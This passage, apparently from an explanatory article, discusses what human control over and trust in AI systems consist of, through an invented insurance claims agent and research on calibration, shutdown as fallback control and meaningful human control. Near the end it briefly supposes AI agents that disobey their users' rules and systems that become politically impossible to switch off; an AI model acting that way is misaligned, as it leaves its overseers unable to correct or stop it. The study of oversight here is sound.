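# Human control over AI systems: understanding, prediction, influence and trust

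## What control and trust mean, with an example

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to bring about the outcomes they want when an AI system does part of the work. Trust is the willingness to depend on a system at some risk because one expects it to perform. Psychologists, engineers, management scholars and philosophers disagree about what control consists of and how it relates to trust. Both subjects are older than AI, and much of their vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and work teams without a close supervisor. Systems that learn from data have made the old problems harder. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a work of management theory, Grote, Parker and Crowston argue that these systems are so complex that even the experts who build them lose control over them.

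### The claims agent

An insurer settles small claims on household policies with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions. A claimant whose freezer thawed in a power cut uploads a form, photographs and receipts. The agent reads them, looks up the policy, checks the claimant's story against outage records and looks for signs of fraud. It then approves or refuses the claim and sends a letter with a short reason.

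A claims handler monitors an AI agent's decisions and can open and overturn any of them. Her manager decides which claims the agent may settle alone and is responsible for the team's costs and complaints. An outside developer built the agent and can change how it works. The decisions determine whether claimants are paid, and claimants can appeal them.

Real insurers already use similar systems. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025 and handles claims for spoiled food under 500 Australian dollars. Seven AI agents check the coverage, the weather, the signs of fraud and the amount due, and the last agent writes a summary for a person, who decides on the payment. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance were processed fully automatically in 2025.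 The imagined agent has more authority than Nemo because its refusals reach claimants unless the handler intervenes.

### Comprehension, prediction and influence

Grote and colleagues use an idea from psychology that people have control in a situation when they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. Understanding, prediction and influence therefore each need a definition.

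Comprehension is understanding what a system is doing and why. The handler comprehends a refused freezer claim when she knows that the outage record shows the power came back after two hours and that the policy pays only after four. It isn't enough for her to know that the agent refused the claim, or to read a fluent reason in the letter if some other feature of the claim drove the decision.

Prediction means being able to say beforehand what the system will do, including what it will do if someone intervenes. The handler may know that a claim without receipts will fail, but to help the claimant she also needs to know whether a bank statement would change the result. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) asks designers to build displays that let users forecast an automated system's next actions and how the system itself is changing. Without such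 cues, users can only react to surprises, and they may have no time to recover when the work is fast, as when a storm brings a month of claims in two days.

People have influence over a system if they can change what it does or what results from it. Everyone in the example has some influence, but some can change more than others. The handler can override a refusal, but this fixes only one claim, and the next identical claim will fail in the same way. The manager can stop the agent from settling a whole class of claims on its own. The developer can correct the underlying fault, though perhaps weeks later. A claimant can appeal, but only if she suspects that something went wrong.

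Other fields use their own terms for these ideas. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) summarises coactive design, a scheme for joint work between people and robots that uses the terms observability, predictability and directability. In research on automation, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) groups the information people have about a machine under performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses the term human controllability for the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what an AI system does.

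| Part of control | Words in use |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Transparency and understanding in psychology and management (Grote and colleagues); observability in coactive design; process and understandability in automation research (Lee and See); explainability in computer science |
| Prediction | Predictability in nearly every field; automation research files it under performance |
| Influence | Directability in coactive design; manual control in automation research; controllability, intervention and override in human-centred AI |

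The terms in each row overlap but are not exact equivalents. Observability concerns whether each partner can see the other's status, but a handler could watch every step of the agent in a log without knowing why one step led to the next. In coactive design, the robot or AI agent should also be able to observe and predict the person. Controllability covers audit trails, regulators and the rule that people keep the final decision, as well as the handler's override button.

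### Control over outcomes and control over people

In management, "control" can also mean constraining other people's behaviour so that it serves the organisation's goals. Suppose the claims team's manager, worried about delays, tells his handlers to overturn no more than three decisions in a hundred. He is exercising managerial control, but his order reduces each handler's own control, meaning her ability to get the right result for a claim. Grote and colleagues separate these two meanings, which are easily confused, and use the word in the handler's sense when they discuss AI.

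Different fields have long meant different things by control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their definitions. Military writers mean a commander's authority over the activities of other units, and a management textbook means the process by which managers make sure that staff carry out their strategies. Control engineers mean adjusting an input to make an output behave as desired. An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these definitions because it is a machine doing a subordinate's job, so the manager's limit on what it may decide alone looks like a staff rule but works like a machine setting.

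Grote and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which someone is accountable if they must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. In their theory, control enables people to avoid bad outcomes and accountability motivates them to do so, so problems arise when one party has control and another is accountable. For example, a handler who signs the refusal letters under a three-in-a-hundred cap is accountable for decisions she is not allowed to change. A developer who alters the agent but never hears about the complaints has control without accountability.

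### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), was written about people. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, because one expects the other to do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose. In the example, the claimant's money and the manager's complaint figures are at stake.

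Trust is different from predictability. Employees can predict that a boss will always punish the bearer of bad news, so they won't risk telling him any. An agent that refuses every claim without an original receipt is also easy to predict, but a family whose papers were lost in the flood has no reason to trust it. Prediction can therefore increase a person's control while lowering their trust. People may also cooperate without trust, because they have no alternative or because a powerful third party would punish bad behaviour.

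Lee and See applied the idea to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a person or a piece of automation, will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation that could hurt them. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Mayer's "willingness" comes one step later than an attitude, closer to an intention. The difference matters to people who build questionnaires, but less to the handler, because both definitions involve an expectation and a risk. Researchers still start from these two works, as *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) does for agents that write code.

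Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, and it does not always match trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point to people who do not trust a system highly but have to rely on it anyway. A handler under the manager's cap is in the same position, and an observer who counted how rarely she overturns the agent would wrongly conclude that she trusts it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found this mistake in research on programming assistants, where several studies treated a high rate of accepted suggestions as trust, although time pressure alone can raise that rate.

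Trustworthiness is a property of the system. It is the degree to which the system deserves to be relied on for a given task. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness in people into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trusting party good) and integrity (keeping to principles that party accepts). Lee and See match these to a machine's performance, purpose and process, respectively. The claims agent shows why benevolence is hard to apply to a machine. If the developer tuned the agent to refuse doubtful claims, the manager may find that it serves his goals well, while a claimant with an honest but untidy file has good reason not to depend on it. Anyone assessing trustworthiness therefore has to specify both the task and whose goals are at stake.

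### Calibrated trust

A person's trust in a system may not match the system's trustworthiness. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the study of this match to work on decision aids in the 1980s, when users followed computer advice that was plainly wrong and, in other settings, ignored warnings that were right. They also found that researchers have never agreed on one definition of appropriate trust. Lee and See's account, still the most influential, uses calibration, resolution and specificity, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose the agent decides 900 of 1,000 claims correctly. Trust is an attitude and more than a percentage, but for simplicity this example measures the handler's trust as the share of claims she expects the agent to get right.

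Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. If an agent is about 90% reliable, a handler who expects about 90% is well calibrated. If she expects 99%, she overtrusts the agent, which can lead to misuse, and if she expects 60%, she undertrusts it (Lee and See say "distrust"), which can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the insurer tests four versions of the agent, which decide 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of claims correctly, and the handler expects 73%, 74%, 76% and 77%. Her average expectation of 75% matches their average accuracy, but her trust has poor resolution. Her expectations span only 4 points while the versions' accuracy spans 30, so she overtrusts the weakest version by 13 points and undertrusts the best by the same amount.

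Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Suppose the agent gets 97% of the 800 spoiled food claims right but only 62% of the 200 water damage claims, which together make up the 900 correct decisions. A handler who expects 90% accuracy everywhere is calibrated to the agent as a whole, but she trusts it too little on food claims and too much on water claims. If her trust had high functional specificity, she would pass the food claims quickly and read the water claims herself. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in the system over time. For example, when the outage records lag behind during a storm, her trust in the agent's refusals should fall that week and recover afterwards.

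The figures also show why more trust is not necessarily better. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies Lee and See's terms to lawyers who check AI tools, measures appropriate reliance by how often a person accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. The four handlers below review the same 1,000 claims. Each claim is either approved or refused, so a handler who overturns a decision either corrects an error or creates one.

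| Handler | Correct decisions accepted (of 900) | Wrong decisions caught (of 100) | Claims decided correctly in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Reads the water claims closely, overturns 80 | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| Overturns 80 at random | 828 | 8 | 836 |
| Suspects everything, overturns 390 | 600 | 90 | 690 |

The handler with the most trust comes second. Making her more suspicious could improve or worsen her results, depending on which decisions she begins to doubt. The second and third handlers accept the same number of decisions but differ by 104 correct claims, so the manager learns very little from an acceptance rate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a work on explainable AI, treats appropriate reliance as the aim and trust as a means to it. Lee and See give real examples of both too much trust and too little. The cruise ship Royal Majesty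 ran aground after its crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours, while paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Trust can be calibrated by luck. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers call such trust well grounded but not justified, because the person had no good evidence for it. More fundamentally, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that calibration requires a standard that doesn't change and someone who knows which decisions were correct, so it suits well-defined problems and misleads elsewhere. Most food claims are well defined, but whether a pipe leaked "suddenly" or "gradually" is often a matter of opinion. The figures may also miss a wrong refusal if the claimant accepts it without appealing. The standard can change too, if handlers who read the agent's letters every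 day slowly come to share its idea of a reasonable claim.

### Two disputes

One disagreement is about what control consists of. Grote and colleagues say it consists of understanding, predictability and influence. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not one directs the AI system itself. In storm week, the handler understands the agent, can foresee its errors and is allowed to overturn any decision, but 3,000 claims arrive and the agent sends out wrong refusals faster than she can read them. She seems to have all three parts of control and is still missing her goal. The manager may understand almost nothing about the model and still keep wrongful refusals rare through spot checks and a generous appeals desk.

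The other dispute is whether control replaces trust or supports it. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision" where direct observation is impractical, and some philosophers go further and say that a person who monitors is not trusting at all. The opposing view is that people trust a system because they can inspect it and step in. Suppose the manager used to have every tenth decision checked and now has every hundredth checked. On the first view, he has replaced some of his control with trust. On the second, the earlier checks gave him grounds to trust the system, and he will need the remaining ones to keep trusting it.

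## Control as understanding, prediction and influence held together

The three-part definition of control that Grote and colleagues apply to AI predates the systems they write about. They draw it from psychologists who studied how people cope with their surroundings, and from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who studied how people run complex, dangerous machinery.

### Roots in psychology and safety research

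In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs that had received unavoidable electric shocks later made no effort to escape shocks they could have avoided. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier proposed that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, and continued to expect this when it was no longer true (Haidt and Rodin, 1999, *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges*). The dogs could now influence the shocks, but this didn't help them because they expected nothing to work.

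In *A guide to constructs of control*, Skinner (1996) sorted more than a hundred terms that psychologists had used for control. She separated objective control, subjective control and the experience of control, and she distinguished agents (who acts), means (what they do) and ends (what results). To have control, a claims handler needs a link from agent to means, so that she can overturn a refusal, and a link from means to ends, so that overturning it gets the claimant paid. Haidt and Rodin credit the psychologist Albert Bandura with the point that beliefs about the two links can differ, since a person may think an action would work but doubt that she could carry it out. In *Perceived Control*, Thompson and Schlehofer describe a person's sense of control as made up of these two beliefs.

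Haidt and Rodin complain that most of this research is about what people believe. Beliefs about control can be wrong, and Thompson and Schlehofer call control unrealistic when a person's sense of it is unconnected to effective action. For AI, actual ability to control the system matters more than the feeling of control. If an override button only files a note that nobody reads, the handler may feel in charge, but pressing it doesn't stop the refusals from going out.

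Psychologists also counted understanding as a kind of control. Averill (1983), revisiting a paper he had published ten years earlier, listed behavioural control (acting directly on the environment), cognitive control (reducing uncertainty and giving events a meaning) and decisional control (having alternatives to choose from). Each kind can lower stress, raise it or do neither, so the case for wanting control cannot be that it always feels good.

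Safety researchers care more about whether the plant keeps running. In slides on resilience, Hollnagel (2010) describes control as the ability to predict, plan and produce, and says that the abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn strengthen it.

Grote and colleagues combine these ideas. They argue that influence is not enough for control, because a person also has to know how to proceed, and with machine learning even the developers may not. They cite Google's image-recognition system, which labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Google reportedly dealt with the fault by blocking the category, and outsiders could not tell whether its developers had looked for the cause and failed to find it or had not tried hard enough. Blocking a label influences the system's output without requiring anyone to know why the system made the mistake.

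Aviation offers two clearer cases. In the Boeing 737 Max crashes, the pilots could not override flawed software. On Air France Flight 447, the pilots could operate the controls. The tubes that measure airspeed had iced over, and the flight computers switched to a mode that required manual flying, but the crew did not understand the situation and so did not act correctly. If control meant only influence, the Air France crew would have had control until the crash. It is more sensible to say, as the three-part definition does, that the pilots lost control in both cases, through a lack of influence in the first and a lack of understanding in the second.

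### Similar lists in robotics and AI safety

Robotics researchers reached a similar definition when they tried to build robots that work alongside people. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out the requirements of observability, predictability and directability. People should be able to see the relevant parts of a robot's status and of what it knows about the task, rely on its actions when they plan their own, and change its behaviour through a command, a suggestion or a timely warning.

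Johnson's team used the scheme in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Operators had a simulated humanoid robot cross mud and debris, attach a hose to a spigot and drive a car, over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. Twenty-six teams qualified. Johnson's team won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. The ranking is weak evidence for the three requirements, since the teams differed in many other ways and nobody entered the same robot with one requirement removed.

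The team's account of how it automated the hose task is more informative. The engineers recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not verify its grasp and the operator could no longer check it. They then made the script run one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. The operator could see what was happening and what came next, but a failure still meant aborting and writing a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs in the contest, the operators used about 50 scripts and did not intervene in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the operators recovered from all eight. The engineers had no control group and were only fixing problems that annoyed them, but each change gave the operator an ability that the previous version lacked.

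In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) started from a different worry, that advanced AI might cause human extinction. They consider three human abilities essential for delegating work to AI: comprehension, instruction and control. They compare this to a chief executive, Alice, delegating to an employee, Bob. Alice needs some grasp of how Bob works and what he can do, and she has to explain her wishes in a way he will understand. If he begins to behave erratically, she must also be able to cancel his access to the building and the computers, or fire him.

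These lists overlap but differ. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger include prediction in comprehension, which they define as understanding how a system works and what it will do. They divide influence into instruction, the ordinary way to direct a system, and control, the fallback for when people can no longer comprehend or instruct it as the designers intended. Shutting the system down counts as control because it overrides every other channel. Grote and colleagues use "control" for the whole set of abilities, so "we have lost control of the system" means something narrower in ARCHES than in their paper.

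Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who apply the idea of control loops to safety management in fields such as nuclear power, argue that successful control requires a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function. The other accounts combine the first two as comprehension, but an operator can have either without the other. For example, an operator with an excellent model of a reactor may have a broken gauge. None of the three-part lists includes a preference function, which ranks outcomes from better to worse.

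The agreement between these fields is worth something, but less than it first appears. Grote and colleagues draw on the work of Woods, who also co-wrote a paper on human-machine teamwork that strongly influenced coactive design, so two of the lists have a source in common. Occupational psychologists recognise the same elements but don't combine them. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, report that their field generally treats job control as influence over one's own work. One model they describe, by Peter Warr, lists the predictability and transparency of events as a separate item. It also implies that too much job control can harm health, as can too little. Some of this disagreement is only about what "control" means. It matters more whether a person who lacks one of the abilities can still reliably get the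 result she wants.

### Each ability on its own

Understanding can exist without prediction or influence. Suppose an auditor works out exactly why the claims agent refused a freezer claim six months earlier. The claim is now closed, and the developer has replaced the model. The auditor understands that one decision, but she cannot predict the next one or change anything.

*Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction* (Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen, 2002) gives everyday examples in which prediction and influence occur separately. Someone who has heard the weather forecast can predict a rainstorm but can't do anything about it, and most people who trust the forecast couldn't explain it. Someone who orders from a menu in a language she can't read has influence without prediction, because her choice decides what arrives but she doesn't know what it will be. The same is true of someone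 using a television remote whose labels have worn off.

Langlois and colleagues call the unlabelled remote a case of control because they think a person has control if her choice makes a difference to the outcome, even if she doesn't know what difference it makes. They describe a 1992 experiment that separated control from predictability, which Seligman had thought "may be next to logically impossible". A device determined how long each participant would have to listen to unpleasant noise. One plug made the device run faster and another made it run slower. Participants who picked a plug reported more influence over the listening time than participants for whom the experimenter tossed a coin, whether or not they could watch the numbers on the device afterwards.

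*Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) tested the idea again with 496 students, who expected to do a dull task for either 2 or 20 minutes. Each student chose among lettered options without knowing which letter meant which time. Students with two different options rated their control over the time at about 26% on average. Students whose two options were identical rated it at about 3% if they answered before choosing and 13% if they answered after. So people distinguish a choice that matters from one that doesn't, even when they don't know which option is which, although the difference disappeared with three or more options.

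These results show that influence is separate from prediction, which fits an older finding. *Controllability and Human Stress*, a review of experiments, reports that people waiting for something unpleasant are less aroused if they have control over it than people who can predict it equally well but can't control it. Having control without using it seems to have the same effect.

But the experiments do not show that influence without prediction gives someone running a claims office the kind of control that matters to them. Participants gave a rating of only 26 per cent, even though their choice fully determined the result. More importantly, "prediction" in these studies meant learning the result after choosing but before experiencing it. Nobody told participants before they chose what each plug or letter would do, and a person needs to know that to choose well.

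### What happens if I do this?

A hypothetical example from the claims office shows how useful this knowledge is. The manager wants the agent to refuse fewer than 2% of valid claims. The agent has two settings, and it wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims under one and 6% under the other.

| What the two settings do | What the manager knows | Chance that he meets his goal |
|---|---|---|
| One gives 1%, the other 6% | Which is which | 100% |
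| One gives 1%, the other 6% | Nothing, so he guesses | 50% |
| Both give 6% | The effect of each | 0% |
| Both give 1% | Nothing | 100% |

A manager who knows which setting gives which rate of wrongful refusals has control over that rate. A manager who has to guess has the same influence over it but picks the wrong setting half the time. If both settings gave 6%, knowledge would not help him, because neither would meet his goal. If both gave 1%, he would meet his goal whichever he chose, but only because of how someone had designed the settings.

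The useful kind of prediction is conditional, meaning that it covers what will happen if a person does one thing or another. Suppose an analyst tells the manager that wrongful refusals will be 6% next month if nobody changes anything. Even if the forecast is perfectly accurate, the manager learns from it only that he has a problem, not whether the other setting would be better or worse.

Psychology's traditional measure of control already has this form. As Cramer and colleagues explain, it is the chance of the wanted outcome under one action minus its chance under another. For the manager who knows his settings, that is 100% minus 0%. The manager who is guessing knows the settings only as "left" and "right", and each has a 50% chance of being the good one, so the difference is zero. James Nickels and his co-workers, who ran the experiment with the plugs, objected that the traditional measure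 mixes influence with predictability. They proposed counting how often the available options lead to different outcomes, and by that count both managers have full control. Their proposal measures influence more cleanly, but the traditional measure is better for deciding whom to put in charge of the switch.

Johnson's team built conditional prediction into its operator display. Before the robot moved, the operator dragged a virtual arm to the position she wanted, and it turned green if the real arm could reach that position and red if it could not. In the hose runs, operators used this tool for 99% of arm commands. For the other 1% they set the joints one at a time, and without that clumsy alternative the team would have failed three of its five runs.

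Explanations of AI decisions can take the same conditional form. Critch and Krueger describe methods that find the few features of a case that would most affect the decision if they changed slightly. With such a method, the handler could find out whether a bank statement would have got the freezer claim approved. They also cite research suggesting that people like explanations that help them predict and intervene later. Fluent rationalisations don't help with this, because a handler who acts on one may ask the claimant for a document that won't change the decision.

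### How the abilities feed one another

The guessing manager can try one setting for a month, count the wrongful refusals and switch if there are too many. Suppose 1,000 valid claims arrive each month, and the wrong setting refuses 60 of them while the right one refuses 10. He has an even chance of starting with the wrong setting, so the trial causes 25 extra wrongful refusals on average. After that, he knows as much as the manager who was told at the outset.

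In this way influence can produce prediction, which is presumably why Hollnagel includes learning among his four abilities. But the trial works only if the manager can see its result. Many claimants never appeal, so a count of successful appeals could make the bad setting look fine. The agent also has to stay the same, because an update from the developer may leave him guessing again. Some situations allow no trial, and the crew of Flight 447 could not try one response, note the result and start again.

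Developers sometimes use their influence to make a system easier to predict. Grote and colleagues give the example of "freezing" a system, which means stopping it from learning once it is accurate enough, so that it stays stable for users. They also report that teams building conversational software for a competition around Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, mostly used scripted rules instead of large language models. Scripts are less impressive in conversation, but developers could keep the output within socially acceptable limits.

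Understanding helps when conditions change. Suppose the manager's good setting relies on outage records and the bad one requires original receipts. In a week of storms, the outage records arrive late, and the good setting, which used to wrongly refuse 1% of valid claims, begins to refuse many more. A manager who knows only its track record leaves it on, but one who knows why it worked can expect trouble before the complaints come in. He may also be able to predict how the other setting will do in a week unlike any before.

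### Are all three necessary?

Control requires influence, however control is defined. If no available action changes the outcome, as with two settings that both give 6%, the manager can't control it. His influence can be indirect, though. A manager who can't change the settings himself but can get the developer to change them within a day has most of the influence he needs.

Getting the result reliably requires conditional prediction, unless trial and error can replace it. Even trial and error requires a little conditional prediction, because the manager has to assume that next month will resemble this one under the same setting, and that switching back will reverse the effects of the switch.

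The claim of necessity is weakest for comprehension. If someone labels the two settings correctly, the manager can meet his goal for as long as the labels stay true, without knowing how the agent reaches its decisions. He still has to know which setting is on and whether this is an ordinary week. Grote and colleagues' wording, that people understand "what is happening", requires little more than that. Knowing why the agent does what it does is often the best source of predictions, especially for conditions nobody has met before, but a person who can get good predictions some other way does not need it.

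Critch and Krueger's fallback fits the definition even though its purpose is to work when comprehension has failed. Someone can unplug a machine she doesn't understand, but she needs to know that the machine will stop and what else will stop with it. Critch and Krueger point out that switching off a malfunctioning system may become politically impossible once food distribution depends on it. People would still be physically able to switch it off, and they could predict what would happen if they did. But like the manager with two bad settings, they would have no action with acceptable consequences.

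The definition therefore works best with a slight change. A person controls an outcome when she can take actions that affect it and can predict well enough what each would do. Understanding how the system works matters because it keeps those predictions accurate.

### Matters of degree

Each ability comes in degrees, and the example can show how the degrees combine. Let *q* be the chance that the manager picks the better setting. Pure guessing gives *q* = 0.5 and full knowledge gives *q* = 1. Let *s* be the share of claims that his setting governs, and suppose that a partner company's software decides the rest and wrongly refuses 6% of valid claims whatever he does. The good setting then gives an overall rate of 6 − 5*s* per cent, and the bad one gives 6%. Compared with guessing, knowledge lowers the expected rate of wrongful refusals by

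5 × *s* × (*q* − 0.5) percentage points.

With full knowledge, the gain is 2.5 points if the setting governs every claim and 1 point if it governs 40% of them. Because the formula multiplies influence by knowledge, the gain is zero if the manager has no influence (*s* = 0) or no knowledge (*q* = 0.5), however much he has of the other. People must therefore hold both abilities together to gain anything.

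The dependence is sharper when the target is fixed. To get below 2%, the manager needs his setting to govern more than 80% of claims. At 40% coverage he can get no lower than 4%, so teaching him what the settings do won't help him meet the target. At 90% coverage the good setting gives 1.5%, so the same teaching raises his chance of meeting the target from 50% to 100%. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for sufficient observability, predictability and directability, rather than the most or the least possible. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and what counts as sufficient depends on the work people and machine have to do together.

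Control also depends on what the person is trying to achieve. With 40% coverage and full knowledge, the manager can choose whether wrongful refusals stay below 5%, but he cannot get them below 2%. His control differs between these two goals even though the agent, the switch and his understanding of both are the same. This is why Wahlström and Rollenhagen's fourth condition, the preference function, is hard to leave out. Without a goal, the manager may know that one setting gives 1% wrongful refusals and the other 6%, and still have no reason to prefer either.

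## Control as getting outcomes that fit human goals and reasons

Under the three-part definition, control depends on what a person understands, foresees and can change. On a rival view, it depends on whether events turn out as people want, or as their reasons require, even if nobody is watching the machine at the time. Chin and colleagues defend a version based on goals, which can be anything a person or organisation wants. Philosophers of technology defend a version based on moral reasons, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons.

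### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, provided the goals are not "a foregone conclusion". A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get what they care about, such as a steady supply of food, whereas most writing on loss of control is about whether people can constrain an AI system.

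Each condition in the definition rules something out. People don't control whether they win a fair lottery, because buying a ticket doesn't reliably produce a win. They don't control the sunrise either, because it happens whatever they do.

The definition separates the entity, which sets a goal, from the system it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company or a research community. In the claims office, the insurer is an entity, and its system includes the AI agent, the handlers, the outage records and the appeals desk. The insurer can control its costs even if a handler doesn't understand the agent. Each claim about control is about a particular entity and a particular goal, so we can't infer from the insurer's control over costs whether a claimant has any control over getting paid.

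Chin and colleagues name four things an entity needs to have control. One is the ability to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing, as when a job seeker gives up on applications and takes early retirement. This ability matters even for someone who hits every target. Suppose the claims manager must keep successful appeals below 2% and discovers that claimants have stopped appealing. If head office won't let him replace the target, he has lost some control.

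The entity's system also needs a working control loop, in which it observes what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and checks what the intervention changed. The manager runs this loop when he rereads a sample of refusals each week, compares the error rate with his target, and moves a troublesome class of claims back to the handlers.

A third need is requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. The last is goal alignment. A delivery company depends on drivers who have their own goals, which it can't rewrite. It offers a bonus for on-time deliveries, so that drivers who pursue the bonus also serve the company. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings doesn't matter, because it doesn't affect the company's goals.

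### Requisite variety

The idea comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who stated it as a law in 1956. Chin and colleagues explain it with a thermostat. A heater that copes with mild weather but not a blizzard lacks the variety to keep a room at 20°C. A powerful heater also lacks it if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year.

Ashby's reasoning is easiest to see in a table. Suppose three things can go wrong in the claims office and the manager has three possible responses. The figures are invented rates of wrongful refusal for each pairing of problem and response.

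| What goes wrong | Hold refusals until records arrive | Return to the agent's previous version | Have handlers retype the forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage records come late | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| The developer ships a faulty update | 9% | 1% | 6% |
| The agent misreads a new claim form | 6% | 9% | 1% |

With all three responses available, the manager can keep the rate at 1% whatever happens. If he can't have the forms retyped, the lowest rate he can get with the new form is 6%. If holding refusals is his only response, the rate will be 1%, 9% or 6%, depending entirely on what goes wrong.

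The general rule follows from counting. Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses, and that no response gives the same result for two different disturbances. At least one response must then cover four or more disturbances, so the office will see at least four different outcomes. With *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the number of outcomes can't fall below *D*/*R*, and holding the outcome steady takes as many responses as there are disturbances. The assumption that a response never gives the same result twice is a strong one, because one general remedy can replace many special ones. For example, a good appeals desk corrects wrongful refusals whatever caused them.

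A person can also have a response available without being free to use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. A handler who is able to overturn any decision has plenty of intrinsic variety. But under the cap of three overturned decisions in a hundred, she has to let five wrong ones through when a storm makes eight in a hundred wrong. The cap keeps her in line with the manager's goals but reduces her ability to cope with events like the storm. Chin and colleagues think this trade-off between alignment and variety is common wherever one party works through another.

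### From effective to meaningful control

Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, similarly define controlling a situation as having enough influence that it develops, or stays, in a way the controlling agent prefers. They add that a drug dealer can have effective control of his attack dog, while a police officer with a well-trained dog has effective control and something more, which they call meaningful control.

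The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arguments over weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners and governments feared that such weapons would kill the wrong people and that nobody could fairly be blamed. They could agree that humans should keep meaningful control, partly because nobody had defined it exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

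### Tracking

A system tracks human reasons when it would behave differently if those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, were different. The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves a tennis final when Federer is about to win. He comes back to a recording of last year's final, mistakes it for the live match and sees Federer win. Federer does win this year, so the viewer's belief that he won is true. But the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so his belief doesn't track the result and, on Nozick's account, isn't knowledge.

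A machine can also be right for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow that happened to appear behind most of the wolves, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The claims agent would have the same fault if it approved claims with long covering letters because honest claimants in its training files happened to write long ones. It would not be under meaningful human control, however good its results were that year.

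Chin and colleagues could reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, since an agent that fails as soon as honest people write shorter letters isn't reliable. The difference is that tracking concerns moral reasons, and somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open. The reasons may belong to a designer or a lawmaker rather than the operator, and they may even be bad. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks his reasons, which is why he is to blame.

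Reasons also differ in how directly they bear on an action. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the example of a self-driving car that responds perfectly to reasons to brake, merge or give way, yet ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. They think such distant reasons become the main problem with AI agents. Their own example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she looked only at monthly patterns, she would notice a breach of confidence too late.

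Baum and colleagues propose that the person using an AI agent set an agenda beforehand, with rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Managers have long supervised people this way, but a human secretary also absorbs the office's values by working there, and can say whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't be relied on to do either, so the values have to be explicit. The plan can fail if the user leaves out something important, if the system mistranslates or disobeys what she wrote, or if she misses the damage when she inspects its work.

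### Tracing

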